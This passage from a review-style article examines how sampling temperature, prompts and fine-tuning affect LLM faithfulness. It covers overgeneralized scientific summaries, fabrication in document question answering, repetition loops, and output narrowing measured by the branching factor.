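The accuracy prompt increased the number of generalized summaries from every model that received it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all models, it multiplied the odds of a generalized summary by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that models treat "inaccuracies" as false statements, and a generic claim need not be false. The step-by-step prompt had no significant overall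 effect, although DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 68.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with summaries that medical experts wrote for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were generalized about as often as the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of being generalized (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), but the ratio varied widely between models. DeepSeek had about 29 times the experts' odds. GPT-4 Turbo at $T = 0.7$ had about twice their odds, a difference that was not statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.0125 for this comparison (p = 0.017).

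### What "76% less likely" means

Peters and Chin-Yee write that generalized conclusions were 76% less likely at $T = 0$ than at $T = 0.7$. This doesn't mean 76% fewer generalized summaries, because the figure refers to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 50% has odds of 1, and 80% has odds of 4. The regression gave a coefficient of −1.432 for the lower temperature, which means

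$$\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0} = e^{-1.432} \times \frac{p_{0.7}}{1 - p_{0.7}} \approx 0.24 \times \frac{p_{0.7}}{1 - p_{0.7}}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_{0.7}$ are the probabilities of a generalized summary at the two temperatures. The effect on the number of cases depends on the starting point:

| Generalized at T = 0.7 | Implied at T = 0 | Reduction in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 72% |
| 50% | 19% | 61% |
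| 89% | 66% | 26% |

A model like LLaMA 3.3, which starts at 89%, would still produce generalized summaries about two thirds of the time at $T = 0$. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.37 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 88% lower odds.

### Temperature or model?

Only 400 of the summaries used $T = 0$. They must come from the five models with an asterisk in the table above, since the researchers could set the temperature only through a programming interface. The regression behind the 76% figure controls for the prompt and the abstract, but not for the model. If the 400 summaries came mostly from models that rarely generalize, the estimated effect of temperature would include a difference between models.

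This distortion could be as large as the reported effect. With the plain prompt at $T = 0.7$, the five models generalized 48.6% of the medical abstracts on average, and Claude 2 generalized 19%. If Claude 2 had supplied all the $T = 0$ summaries, a simple comparison with that average would show 75% lower odds of generalization even if temperature had no effect. The figure would be 46% if GPT-3.5 Turbo had supplied them. With GPT-4 Turbo there would be almost no distortion, and with LLaMA 3.3 it would be in the opposite direction, hiding a benefit of low temperature.

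A second regression helps with this problem by separating the models. Temperature remained significant (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.025), so model identity is less likely to explain the whole effect. However, the test covers three settings at once (0, 0.7 and the unknown settings of the public websites), so a difference between the websites and the programming interfaces could contribute to the result. The p-value also does not give the direction or size of the effect at $T = 0$.

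The size of the original estimate is another reason for caution. In the first regression, the models' log-odds of a generalized conclusion at $T = 0.7$ are 0.693 higher than those of the original abstracts. Subtracting 1.432 for the lower temperature leaves −0.739, or about half the odds of the originals. If the estimate is right, the models at $T = 0$ narrowed the scientists' claims more often than they broadened them. Some narrowing is possible, since LLaMA 2 removed broad claims from 17 of 200 abstracts even at $T = 0.7$, but a net narrowing this large would be surprising.

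The paper's tables of counts cover only $T = 0.7$ and the public websites, so they can't be used to compare the same model at two temperatures. Peters and Chin-Yee have posted all the responses online, and matching them by model and abstract would show how much of the effect remains. Until someone does this, their result is moderate evidence that $T = 0$ does not broaden claims and weak evidence about how much it narrows them.

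### Does low temperature preserve qualifiers by copying?

If low temperature does preserve the scope of claims, the most likely reason is that the model copies more of its source. Suppose a model is about to copy a ten-token qualifier, such as "in adults over 65 with mild hypertension". At each step, the source's next token has a probability of 80%, and a single alternative has the other 20%. At $T = 1$, the model copies all ten tokens 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). At $T = 0.5$, the probability of copying each token rises to 94%, so the model copies the full qualifier 55% of the time, while greedy decoding always does.

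On this account, the common-phrasing hypothesis is wrong about which text is most probable. When the abstract is in the prompt, its own wording can become more probable than a bare generic, even if the bare generic is the most common phrasing on the internet. The summary would also keep the abstract's past tense, which matters a great deal because the label depends mostly on tense.

Two studies found that models stay closer to their sources than human writers do. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had open models write very short summaries of scientific abstracts and found that they kept more of the original vocabulary and rhetorical structure than human writers did. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that five newer models compressed the source less and followed its order more closely than human writers did. Both studies compare models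 with people, so they don't show that a lower temperature increases copying.

A summary can stay close to the source's wording and still broaden its claims. The DeepSeek summary about bariatric surgery reused most of the abstract's words but counted as broader because of one verb. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested on full articles broadened claims more than human experts did, even though models tend to copy more than people. Liu and colleagues generated summaries with greedy decoding and found fewer modifiers per noun phrase in them than in human summaries. Many limits on a claim are modifiers, as in "adults over 65 with mild hypertension". Greedy decoding can evidently keep a source's order and vocabulary while trimming its noun phrases.

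If the model copies more at $T = 0$, it should add fewer broad claims when summarizing restricted abstracts and also remove fewer when summarizing generalized ones. The summaries should then be about as general as their sources, which the study's data could test. Copying can't explain summaries having half the originals' odds of being generalized, so it could account for only part of the estimated effect.

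### Later tests on summaries and rewritten documents

Liu and colleagues also tested temperature directly on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 120 source texts ranged from Chinese novels to European Union laws. Human raters scored the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often they preferred the human summary to the models', so a lower figure is better for the models.

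| Condition | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, T = 0 | 68% | 71% |
| Detailed prompt, T = 0.3 | 69% | 70% |
| Detailed prompt, T = 0.7 | 69% | 70% |
| One-sentence prompt, T = 0 | 74% | 75% |
| Detailed prompt, listing the main claims first | 65% | 66% |
| Detailed prompt, then self-correction | 64% | 69% |

Temperature changed the faithfulness figure by one percentage point, and replacing the detailed prompt with a single sentence changed it by six. With only 120 texts, the test could easily miss a small effect. It also measured overall faithfulness, so a rater might not penalize a change from "reduced" to "reduces". The result therefore doesn't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, but it makes a large effect of temperature on overall faithfulness unlikely in these models, at least between 0 and 0.7.

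Detailed prompts improved faithfulness in this test, whereas a prompt warning against inaccuracies led to broader claims in the earlier one. One difference is that most of the detailed prompts explicitly forbade information absent from the source, which rules out invented details but not missing qualifiers.

Models still invented details at $T = 0$. In their main evaluation, which used greedy decoding throughout, Liu and colleagues checked individual claims against outside sources as well as the source text. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries on average, and the models had particular trouble with claims that required reasoning or synthesis. For science news, however, the human summaries scored below the models' average when claims were checked only against the source text. The human writers often added correct background on purpose, which such a check counts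 as an error.

Greedy decoding can even produce an invented detail more often than sampling at higher temperatures does. In *Grounded Optimization*, GPT-4.1-nano adapted 25 synthetic résumés to job advertisements. Detected errors fell at higher temperatures because the model less often added cloud-computing products from a provider that the original job entry did not mention. The table shows the total number of these errors, along with anachronisms, meaning technologies that didn't yet exist at the time of the job. The safeguards in the last column included instructions stating which technologies were possible at which dates.

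| Temperature | Wrong cloud provider, no safeguards | Anachronisms, no safeguards | Anachronisms, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 8 | 4 |

Four of the five job advertisements asked for particular cloud or AI skills. Naming a product in the prompt probably made it a likely continuation, so greedy decoding could still produce it. Many of the invented details were likely, contrary to the assumption behind the unlikely-token hypothesis.

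With safeguards, the pattern reversed. The instructions made anachronisms unlikely, but the number rose from one to four in 25 résumés as the temperature increased. At $T = 1$, but not at $T = 0$, the model gave a bank analyst experience with vector databases in a job that ended in 2019. This increase is weak evidence, and the decline without safeguards could also be chance. But both patterns are consistent with low temperature mainly reinforcing whatever the prompt has made likely.

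The prompt had a much larger effect. At $T = 0$, instructing the model to preserve the résumé's facts reduced detected errors from 62 to zero. However, none of the detectors checked for lost qualifiers, so the experiment measured embellishment and provides almost no evidence about scope.

There is less evidence on scope for newer models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch used the three prompts from Peters and Chin-Yee to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's own study. The broad claims did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls the test anecdotal, and it used only one article, whose subject, overgeneralization, makes it an unusual source. The result is still a reason not to assume that the 2025 rates apply to current models.

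### When broader wording is legitimate

Grawitch mainly objects to the standard of comparison. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and the discussion sections of the same papers routinely make stronger claims. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means. On this view, moving from "participants reported lower anxiety" to "the intervention reduces anxiety" may be a reasonable inference, and the study measures how closely summaries follow the original wording rather than whether they distort the evidence.

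Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this in their paper, writing that broad claims can be justified and useful, and that they did not assess whether any particular claim was warranted. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the scope of the original. In an email quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters added that generalization can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

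The objection works well for the bariatric surgery summary, which kept the population and the comparison. It is weaker for the dulaglutide summary, which turned a finding of superiority to placebo over 26 weeks into a general statement that the drug is effective and safe. The caution of abstracts also doesn't explain the whole result, because the gap appeared with full-length articles too, where the models' odds of generalizing were 6.72 times those of the articles themselves.

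Grawitch is right that the figures don't measure false statements. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press release about the study, describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That number comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, summarizing medical abstracts with the accuracy prompt. It includes cases of broader wording whether or not the broader claim was true.

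In one study, the wording of research conclusions affected how widely readers thought they applied. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". On average, they rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. The past tense also made a conclusion slightly more credible, while hedges made it less credible.

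So readers do notice the change that the 2025 study counted, but the average effect is only about a third of a point. Moving from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may not reliably stop lay readers from overgeneralizing. This weakens the case for one remedy in the 2025 study, having chatbots summarize results in the past tense. A lower temperature would also do little for lay readers if it preserved only the verb tense. Peters and colleagues did not compare the three wordings with an explicit limit such as "in adults over 65", which might help more.

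They also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic, and 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses, while DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "this study suggests" in 56%. Both models ran at their websites' default settings. If these survey preferences carried over to summaries, greedy decoding would push ChatGPT-5 towards the generic and DeepSeek-V3.1 towards the hedge.

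## Experiments on factual and document-based answers at different temperatures

Questions with known answers are easier to score than summaries, so researchers have tested many more models and temperatures on such questions. Accuracy changes only slightly between $T = 0$ and $T = 1$ in most of these experiments. The larger effects occur when text generation breaks down. Some models produce incoherent text above $T = 1$, and greedy decoding sometimes makes a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit.

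*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze, 2024) reports an early experiment in which nine models answered multiple-choice problems with five prompting techniques, at temperatures from 0 to 1.6. Accuracy showed no statistically significant change between 0 and 1. But multiple-choice problems leave little room for invention, because the model only has to pick a listed answer. Most newer experiments use open questions.

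### Questions about documents with known contents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Every question therefore had a known answer, and no language model had to judge the replies. The questions tested three abilities:

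- Grounding: finding a fact in a single document.
- Aggregation: counting, adding up or comparing facts from several documents.
- Resisting fabrication: recognizing that the documents don't contain the answer. Some of these questions concerned things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others asked for a detail that one particular document leaves out.

The fabrication rate is the share of questions about absent information that a model gets wrong, usually by inventing an answer. It is the closest thing in this experiment to a measure of embellishment.

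All 35 models received documents totalling 32,000 tokens (32K), very roughly 24,000 English words. Roig also tested 26 of them at 128K and 11 at 200K. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per temperature. Some models ran on more than one type of hardware, which gave 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Roig works at the company Kamiwaza AI and developed the test method there earlier.

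The table shows how many of the 90 combinations did best at each setting. For fabrication, "best" means the lowest rate. The last column is the number that did best at the higher temperatures, divided by three.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best | Average wins per higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) | 12 |
| Grounding | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) | 16 |
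| Aggregation | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) | 13 |
| Fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) | 16 |

### One low temperature against three higher ones

Roig concludes from the last row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The counts don't support this, because they compare $T = 0$ with three higher temperatures combined. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 25% of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23 of them. $T = 0$ had the lowest rate in 42, compared with an average of 16 for each higher temperature.

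The 25% baseline is probably too low, so this result may be weaker evidence for $T = 0$ than it looks. At a higher temperature, the eight runs give different answers, and averaging them reduces the effect of chance. At $T = 0$ the runs are nearly identical, so averaging reduces it very little. A score that depends more on chance comes both first and last more often.

If the eight runs at $T = 0$ were identical and random variation were normally distributed, the $T = 0$ average would have eight times the variance of the others. $T = 0$ would then come first about 39% of the time even if temperature had no effect. The 47% for fabrication is not far above that. The 60% for overall accuracy is well above it, although the 90 results are not independent because the same model appears in several.

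Roig's counts therefore give moderate evidence that $T = 0$ improves overall accuracy, but no good evidence that it raises or lowers fabrication. Comparing $T = 0$ with each higher temperature separately would be easier to interpret, because each setting in a pair would have a 50% chance of doing better if temperature had no effect.

### How much the temperature matters

Overall accuracy differed little between temperatures. At 32K, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 8.8 points, for the small Llama 3.2 3B. At 200K, most gaps were below 2 points. Accuracy on aggregation varied more with temperature, with gaps of up to 11.9 points.

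The choice of model mattered far more than the temperature. With each model at its best temperature, overall accuracy at 32K ranged from 24.8% to 97.4%. The models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5, a large Chinese model, to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a small IBM model. Longer documents also reduced accuracy more than a poor temperature did, with a median drop of 10.4 points in overall accuracy from 32K to 128K.

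Some of the small differences between temperatures are noise. Roig ran Qwen3 235B at $T = 0$ on two servers with the same hardware and got fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. Across six models, the range in overall accuracy over four temperatures was 1.3 to 9.4 times the difference between two hardware platforms. By chance alone, the range of four values would be about 1.8 times the difference between two, so temperature seems to have changed accuracy in five of the six models, but by only 1.3 to 3.6 points.

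Choosing a temperature for accuracy alone also adds little fabrication. At 32K, switching from the temperature and hardware with the highest overall accuracy to those with the least fabrication lowers the fabrication rate by less than one point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest reduction is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

A model can be good at finding facts in documents and still often invent answers when the documents don't contain them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air found facts about equally well, with best grounding scores of 90% and 91%. But on questions about absent information, Llama's lowest rate of invented answers was 49.5%, compared with 3.4% for GLM 4.5 Air. Roig attributes the difference to training, because fabrication rates were more closely related to model family than to the number of parameters.

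### Repetition loops under greedy decoding

The strongest argument against $T = 0$ in Roig's data is that some answers never end. When a phrase has already appeared several times, another repetition can become the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding then selects it every time, and each repetition makes the next one more likely. Sampling can leave the loop by drawing a less probable token.

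Even a small chance of moving on after each repetition is usually enough to end a loop at $T = 1$. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of repeating a phrase once more and a 5% chance of moving on. At $T = 1$, it has an 8% chance of repeating the phrase 50 times in a row ($0.95^{50}$). At $T = 0.5$, the probability of each repetition rises to 99.7%, so the chance of 50 in a row is 87%, and with greedy decoding it is 100%.

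Roig counted the answers that reached the maximum length without finishing. At 32K most models had almost none, but they became more common with longer documents. The table gives the percentage of unfinished answers for five of the most affected models.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version), 200K | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
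| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32K | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Roig emphasizes that GLM 4.7 failed 48 times as often at $T = 0$ as at $T = 1$. The ratio is large mainly because failures at $T = 1$ were extremely rare; the difference is only about 2.5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is 7 but the difference is 12 points, which matters much more to users.

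An unfinished answer may be coherent text that reached the token limit rather than a loop. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, had a language model label a sample of unfinished answers to reasoning problems, and it labelled all those from Llama 3.1 8B at $T = 0.7$ as coherent text cut off by the limit. That limit was only 512 or 1,024 tokens, so answers could easily reach it. In Roig's data, the steady decline in unfinished answers as temperature rises fits loops better than long-windedness, but the 8.44% of unfinished answers from Qwen3 4B at $T = 1$ may include both.

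A loop differs from an invented fact in that the user gets no usable answer but usually notices the failure. Loops probably also lower the accuracy scores at $T = 0$, since a response that never reaches an answer is unlikely to be correct. Greedy decoding might therefore do better on long documents if something else prevented the loops. Roig suggests a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable, but did not test one. Such a penalty could cause errors when a correct answer has to repeat a name or a number.

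### Recalling facts without documents

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what models could recall from training, without documents, using 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which reputable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. The researchers prompted models to state every value they could recall. Recall was "complete" if an answer contained all the verified values, "partial" if it contained only some, and "failed" if it contained none or gave a wrong one.

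This comes close to a direct test of the common-phrasing hypothesis, with facts in place of qualifiers. One value is usually more common in web text than the other. If a low temperature favours common content, $T = 0$ should make models omit the rarer value more often, and answers should move from complete to partial recall. Pan and colleagues compared $T = 0$ with $T = 1$ in four models and kept all other settings the same:

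| Model | Complete, T = 0 / T = 1 | Partial, T = 0 / T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 / T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% / 16.0% | 57.5% / 56.2% | 26.7% / 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% / 20.7% | 56.4% / 56.3% | 22.7% / 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% / 22.7% | 54.5% / 52.9% | 23.0% / 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% / 11.8% | 58.2% / 58.7% | 30.4% / 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Partial recall was up to 1.6 points higher at $T = 0$, but mainly because fewer answers failed. The models did not omit noticeably more of the rarer values.

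Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each value in a large collection of web pages. Complete recall was about 15 points higher when support for the rarer value was one standard deviation higher. This is only a correlation, and the collection is a stand-in for the models' unknown training data, but it suggests that models omit the rarer value mostly because they never learned it well. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than changing the temperature, and raised GPT-OSS-120B's complete recall by 12.9 points.

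The test is limited as evidence about ordinary use because the prompt asked for all known values, so a model that listed two was following an instruction. Someone who just asks when Mother Teresa was born might get one date, and temperature could then matter more.

### Why one study found a steady decline

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) seems to contradict these results. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, in all five models tested and on all three sets of factual questions. In some cases the small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

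Part of this decline comes from how the researchers selected questions. For each model and question set, they kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at $T = 0$, with an exact match to the reference answer. They then asked each question ten times at every higher temperature. Accuracy at $T = 0$ was 100% by construction, so it could only fall. The test excluded questions that the model got wrong at $T = 0$, though it might sometimes have answered them correctly with sampling.

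To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and considers two answers to each. It gives the right answer a probability of 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the other half.

| Questions | Accuracy with greedy decoding | Accuracy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with the right answer at 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 500 with the right answer at 40% | 0% | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

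Temperature doesn't change overall accuracy here, but a researcher who kept only the questions that greedy decoding answered correctly would see accuracy drop from 100% to 60%.

Selection can't explain the whole decline. In the example, accuracy on the selected questions would fall only from 60% to 55% between $T = 1$ and $T = 2$. With a real vocabulary, high temperatures can also make the output incoherent. Fastowski and colleagues allowed only five tokens per answer and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so incoherent text would usually count as a factual error.

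Their data are more useful for comparing types of fact. Higher temperatures affected answers that were numbers or places least and names of people most. The researchers suggest that numbers are more stable because they take fewer tokens, which leaves fewer chances to sample a wrong one. If that is right, sampling should introduce more wrong names than wrong years.

Fastowski and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty at $T = 0$ predicted the temperature at which an answer "broke", meaning that fewer than half of the ten runs were correct. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. The correlation averaged −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Uncertain answers tended to break at lower temperatures, but entropy at $T = 0$ was a poor predictor of the temperature at which an answer broke.

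### What happens above T = 1

Above $T = 1$, results depend heavily on the model. Besides the summarization scores reported earlier, Li and colleagues measured instruction following, causal reasoning and other abilities. Instruction following barely changed up to $T = 1$, then dropped suddenly at a temperature that was higher for larger models. The last two columns show how much the most affected model's score varied across temperatures, relative to its performance. The classification task asked models to label a question after reading a long list of examples.

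| Parameters | Where instruction following dropped | Variation in causal reasoning | Variation in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 billion | T = 1.0–1.3 | 146% | 122% |
| 6–13 billion | T = 1.3–1.6 | 49% | 56% |
| 40–80 billion | T = 1.6–1.9 | 19% | 20% |

In causal reasoning, however, the medium and large models did slightly better at the higher temperature of $T = 1.3$. Li and colleagues also chose the temperature to suit each task in a set of language-understanding tests. Compared with a fixed $T = 1$, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 25% to 49%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained about one percentage point, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B did not improve.

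However, size does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures when comparing across model families. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with instructions to reason before answering. Between $T = 0.7$ and $T = 1.3$, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points, while the other seven lost at most 10. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was in the more stable group, while Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model from the same developer, was in the other. Training after the base model stage also mattered. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

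La Rosa then looked at what had replaced the correct answers. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that reached the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of complete but wrong answers did not rise. The labelling model classified all the sampled unfinished answers from Llama 3.1 8B at $T = 1.3$ as degenerate text. In these models, a bad token seems to have derailed the whole response more often than it led to the failure that the unlikely-token hypothesis predicts, a fluent answer with a few invented details.

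Scores fell more when answers were longer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, only two of the 13 models lost more than 12 points. Responses were about half as long as on MMLU-Pro, which left fewer opportunities to draw a bad token. Depending on the scoring rule, the same breakdown can also appear as false information in one test and as missing output in another. Incoherent text usually contains some number, so the GSM8K scoring program recorded it as a wrong answer, whereas the MMLU-Pro program recorded no answer.

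These experiments also used different sampling rules. Li and colleagues used top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$, whereas La Rosa's figures come from sampling without truncation. This may be why several of the 7-to-9-billion-parameter models had already broken down at $T = 1.3$. With the best truncation rule for each case, the fragile models came within six points of their accuracy at $T = 0.7$. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, so the exact losses are uncertain, but drops of 30 points or more are too large to be noise.

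### False details in the question

Some clinical users may ask questions that contain errors. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in short patient descriptions. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of ignoring or questioning it. They tested whether a warning in the prompt or a temperature of zero would reduce these errors compared with default settings.

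Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. The warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best-performing model, from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues found no significant improvement from changing the temperature.

This fits the earlier experiments by Sadi and colleagues and those in *Grounded Optimization*, which suggested that a prompt can make a false detail a likely continuation. Unlike a lower temperature, a warning changes the probabilities before decoding begins.

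Kabakuş (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination*, also found that instructions mattered more than temperature. Three small models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Giving the models example answers produced the highest average overlap with the reference answers, but this was only 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score that low is weak evidence about truthfulness, since a correct answer worded differently would also score poorly. The clinical result is stronger evidence because it is a count of a specific error.

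### Why answers change more than average scores

Temperature can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays the same. In the example with 1,000 questions, greedy decoding changed the accuracy on each half by 40 points, but the two changes cancelled out.

Greedy decoding changes the average fabrication rate only if the questions a model usually declines are more or less common than those it usually answers with a fabrication. If a model had a 70% chance of declining each question about absent information, greedy decoding would reduce fabrication from 30% to zero. If the chance were 30%, fabrication would rise from 70% to 100%. This could explain why temperature did not affect all of Roig's models in the same direction. With 128K of documents, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 7.7% of answers at $T = 0$ and 9.8% at $T = 1$ on one hardware platform. At 32K, the older DeepSeek V3 fabricated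 almost 29% at $T = 0$ but 26.5% at its best setting. The second difference is small enough to be noise, so the explanation still needs a question-by-question test.

Setting $T = 0$ can therefore guarantee that a user who asks a question once gets an invented answer that sampling would have produced only some of the time. Asking again at $T = 0$ would not reveal the problem.

The scores also do not measure all of epistemic fidelity. If a question asks what velatrin does, most of these tests would mark "it lowers blood pressure" correct with or without "in adults over 65". The small effects on accuracy are therefore compatible with the much larger effect on scope that Peters and Chin-Yee reported for summaries.

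Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed measure in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*. They gave four models with about 7 billion parameters each a health question and a relevant text, and broke each answer into simple statements of the form "subject, relation, object". They scored the similarity of these statements to those in a reference answer and in the text from 0 to 1. The table shows the similarity to the reference answers for 400 consumer health questions.

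| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.689 | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.693 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.649 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.644 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.556 | 0.466 |

The three instruction-tuned models hardly changed. Falcon-7B, included as a baseline, lost almost a quarter of its score, and its similarity to the supplied text fell from 0.646 to 0.520. Even this measure could miss a change of scope, because "Velatrin, lowers, blood pressure" is a complete statement in this format and may leave out the patients' age.

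## Measurements of how fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs

Most models in the experiments so far were fine-tuned chat models, and changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually made little difference to their accuracy, possibly because fine-tuning had already concentrated the probabilities on a few options. Researchers call this concentration mode collapse when a model keeps producing a few similar responses even though many others would be as good.

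### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman measure this concentration in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is based on the average entropy per token. For a text of $N$ tokens, with $p_{t,i}$ as the probability of token $i$ at step $t$, the branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right) \qquad H_t = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \ln p_{t,i}$$

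A model that chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step has a branching factor of 10. For the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the branching factor is 2.3 at $T = 1$ and 1.6 at $T = 0.5$.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and fine-tuned Llama models, at $T = 1$ with top-p at 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories. Fine-tuning divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at some opening positions. A branching factor of 1.2 is about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%, so decoding settings have almost no effect on which token is chosen at those positions. Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt complexity did.

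The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and fine-tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again. Models seem to become more predictable just by continuing their own text, so temperature probably has the most influence near the start of an answer.

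### Why fine-tuned models react less to decoding settings

A low branching factor should make a model less sensitive to decoding. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, with reasoning before each answer:

| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
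| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned to reason | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |

The paper summarizes the losses as typically under 10% for fine-tuned models and up to 31% for base models. The first figure is low, because the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 20%, slightly more than the much larger Llama 3 70B base model. But each fine-tuned model lost less than its own base model.

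At $T = 0.6$, base and fine-tuned models had almost the same branching factor on these questions (1.31 and 1.28 for the 70B pair). The gap was much wider in the main measurements at $T = 1$, so a low temperature may produce much of the same narrowing in a base model as fine-tuning does.

Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning mainly steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model can already produce. The Llama 3 70B base model wrote most of each answer, but a small fine-tuned model supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. A short opening in the style of a chat model, such as "Sure", therefore seems enough to make a base model predictable. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the opening, because the small model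 could also supply words later.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses for preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this "typicality bias", training rewards familiar wording as well as quality.

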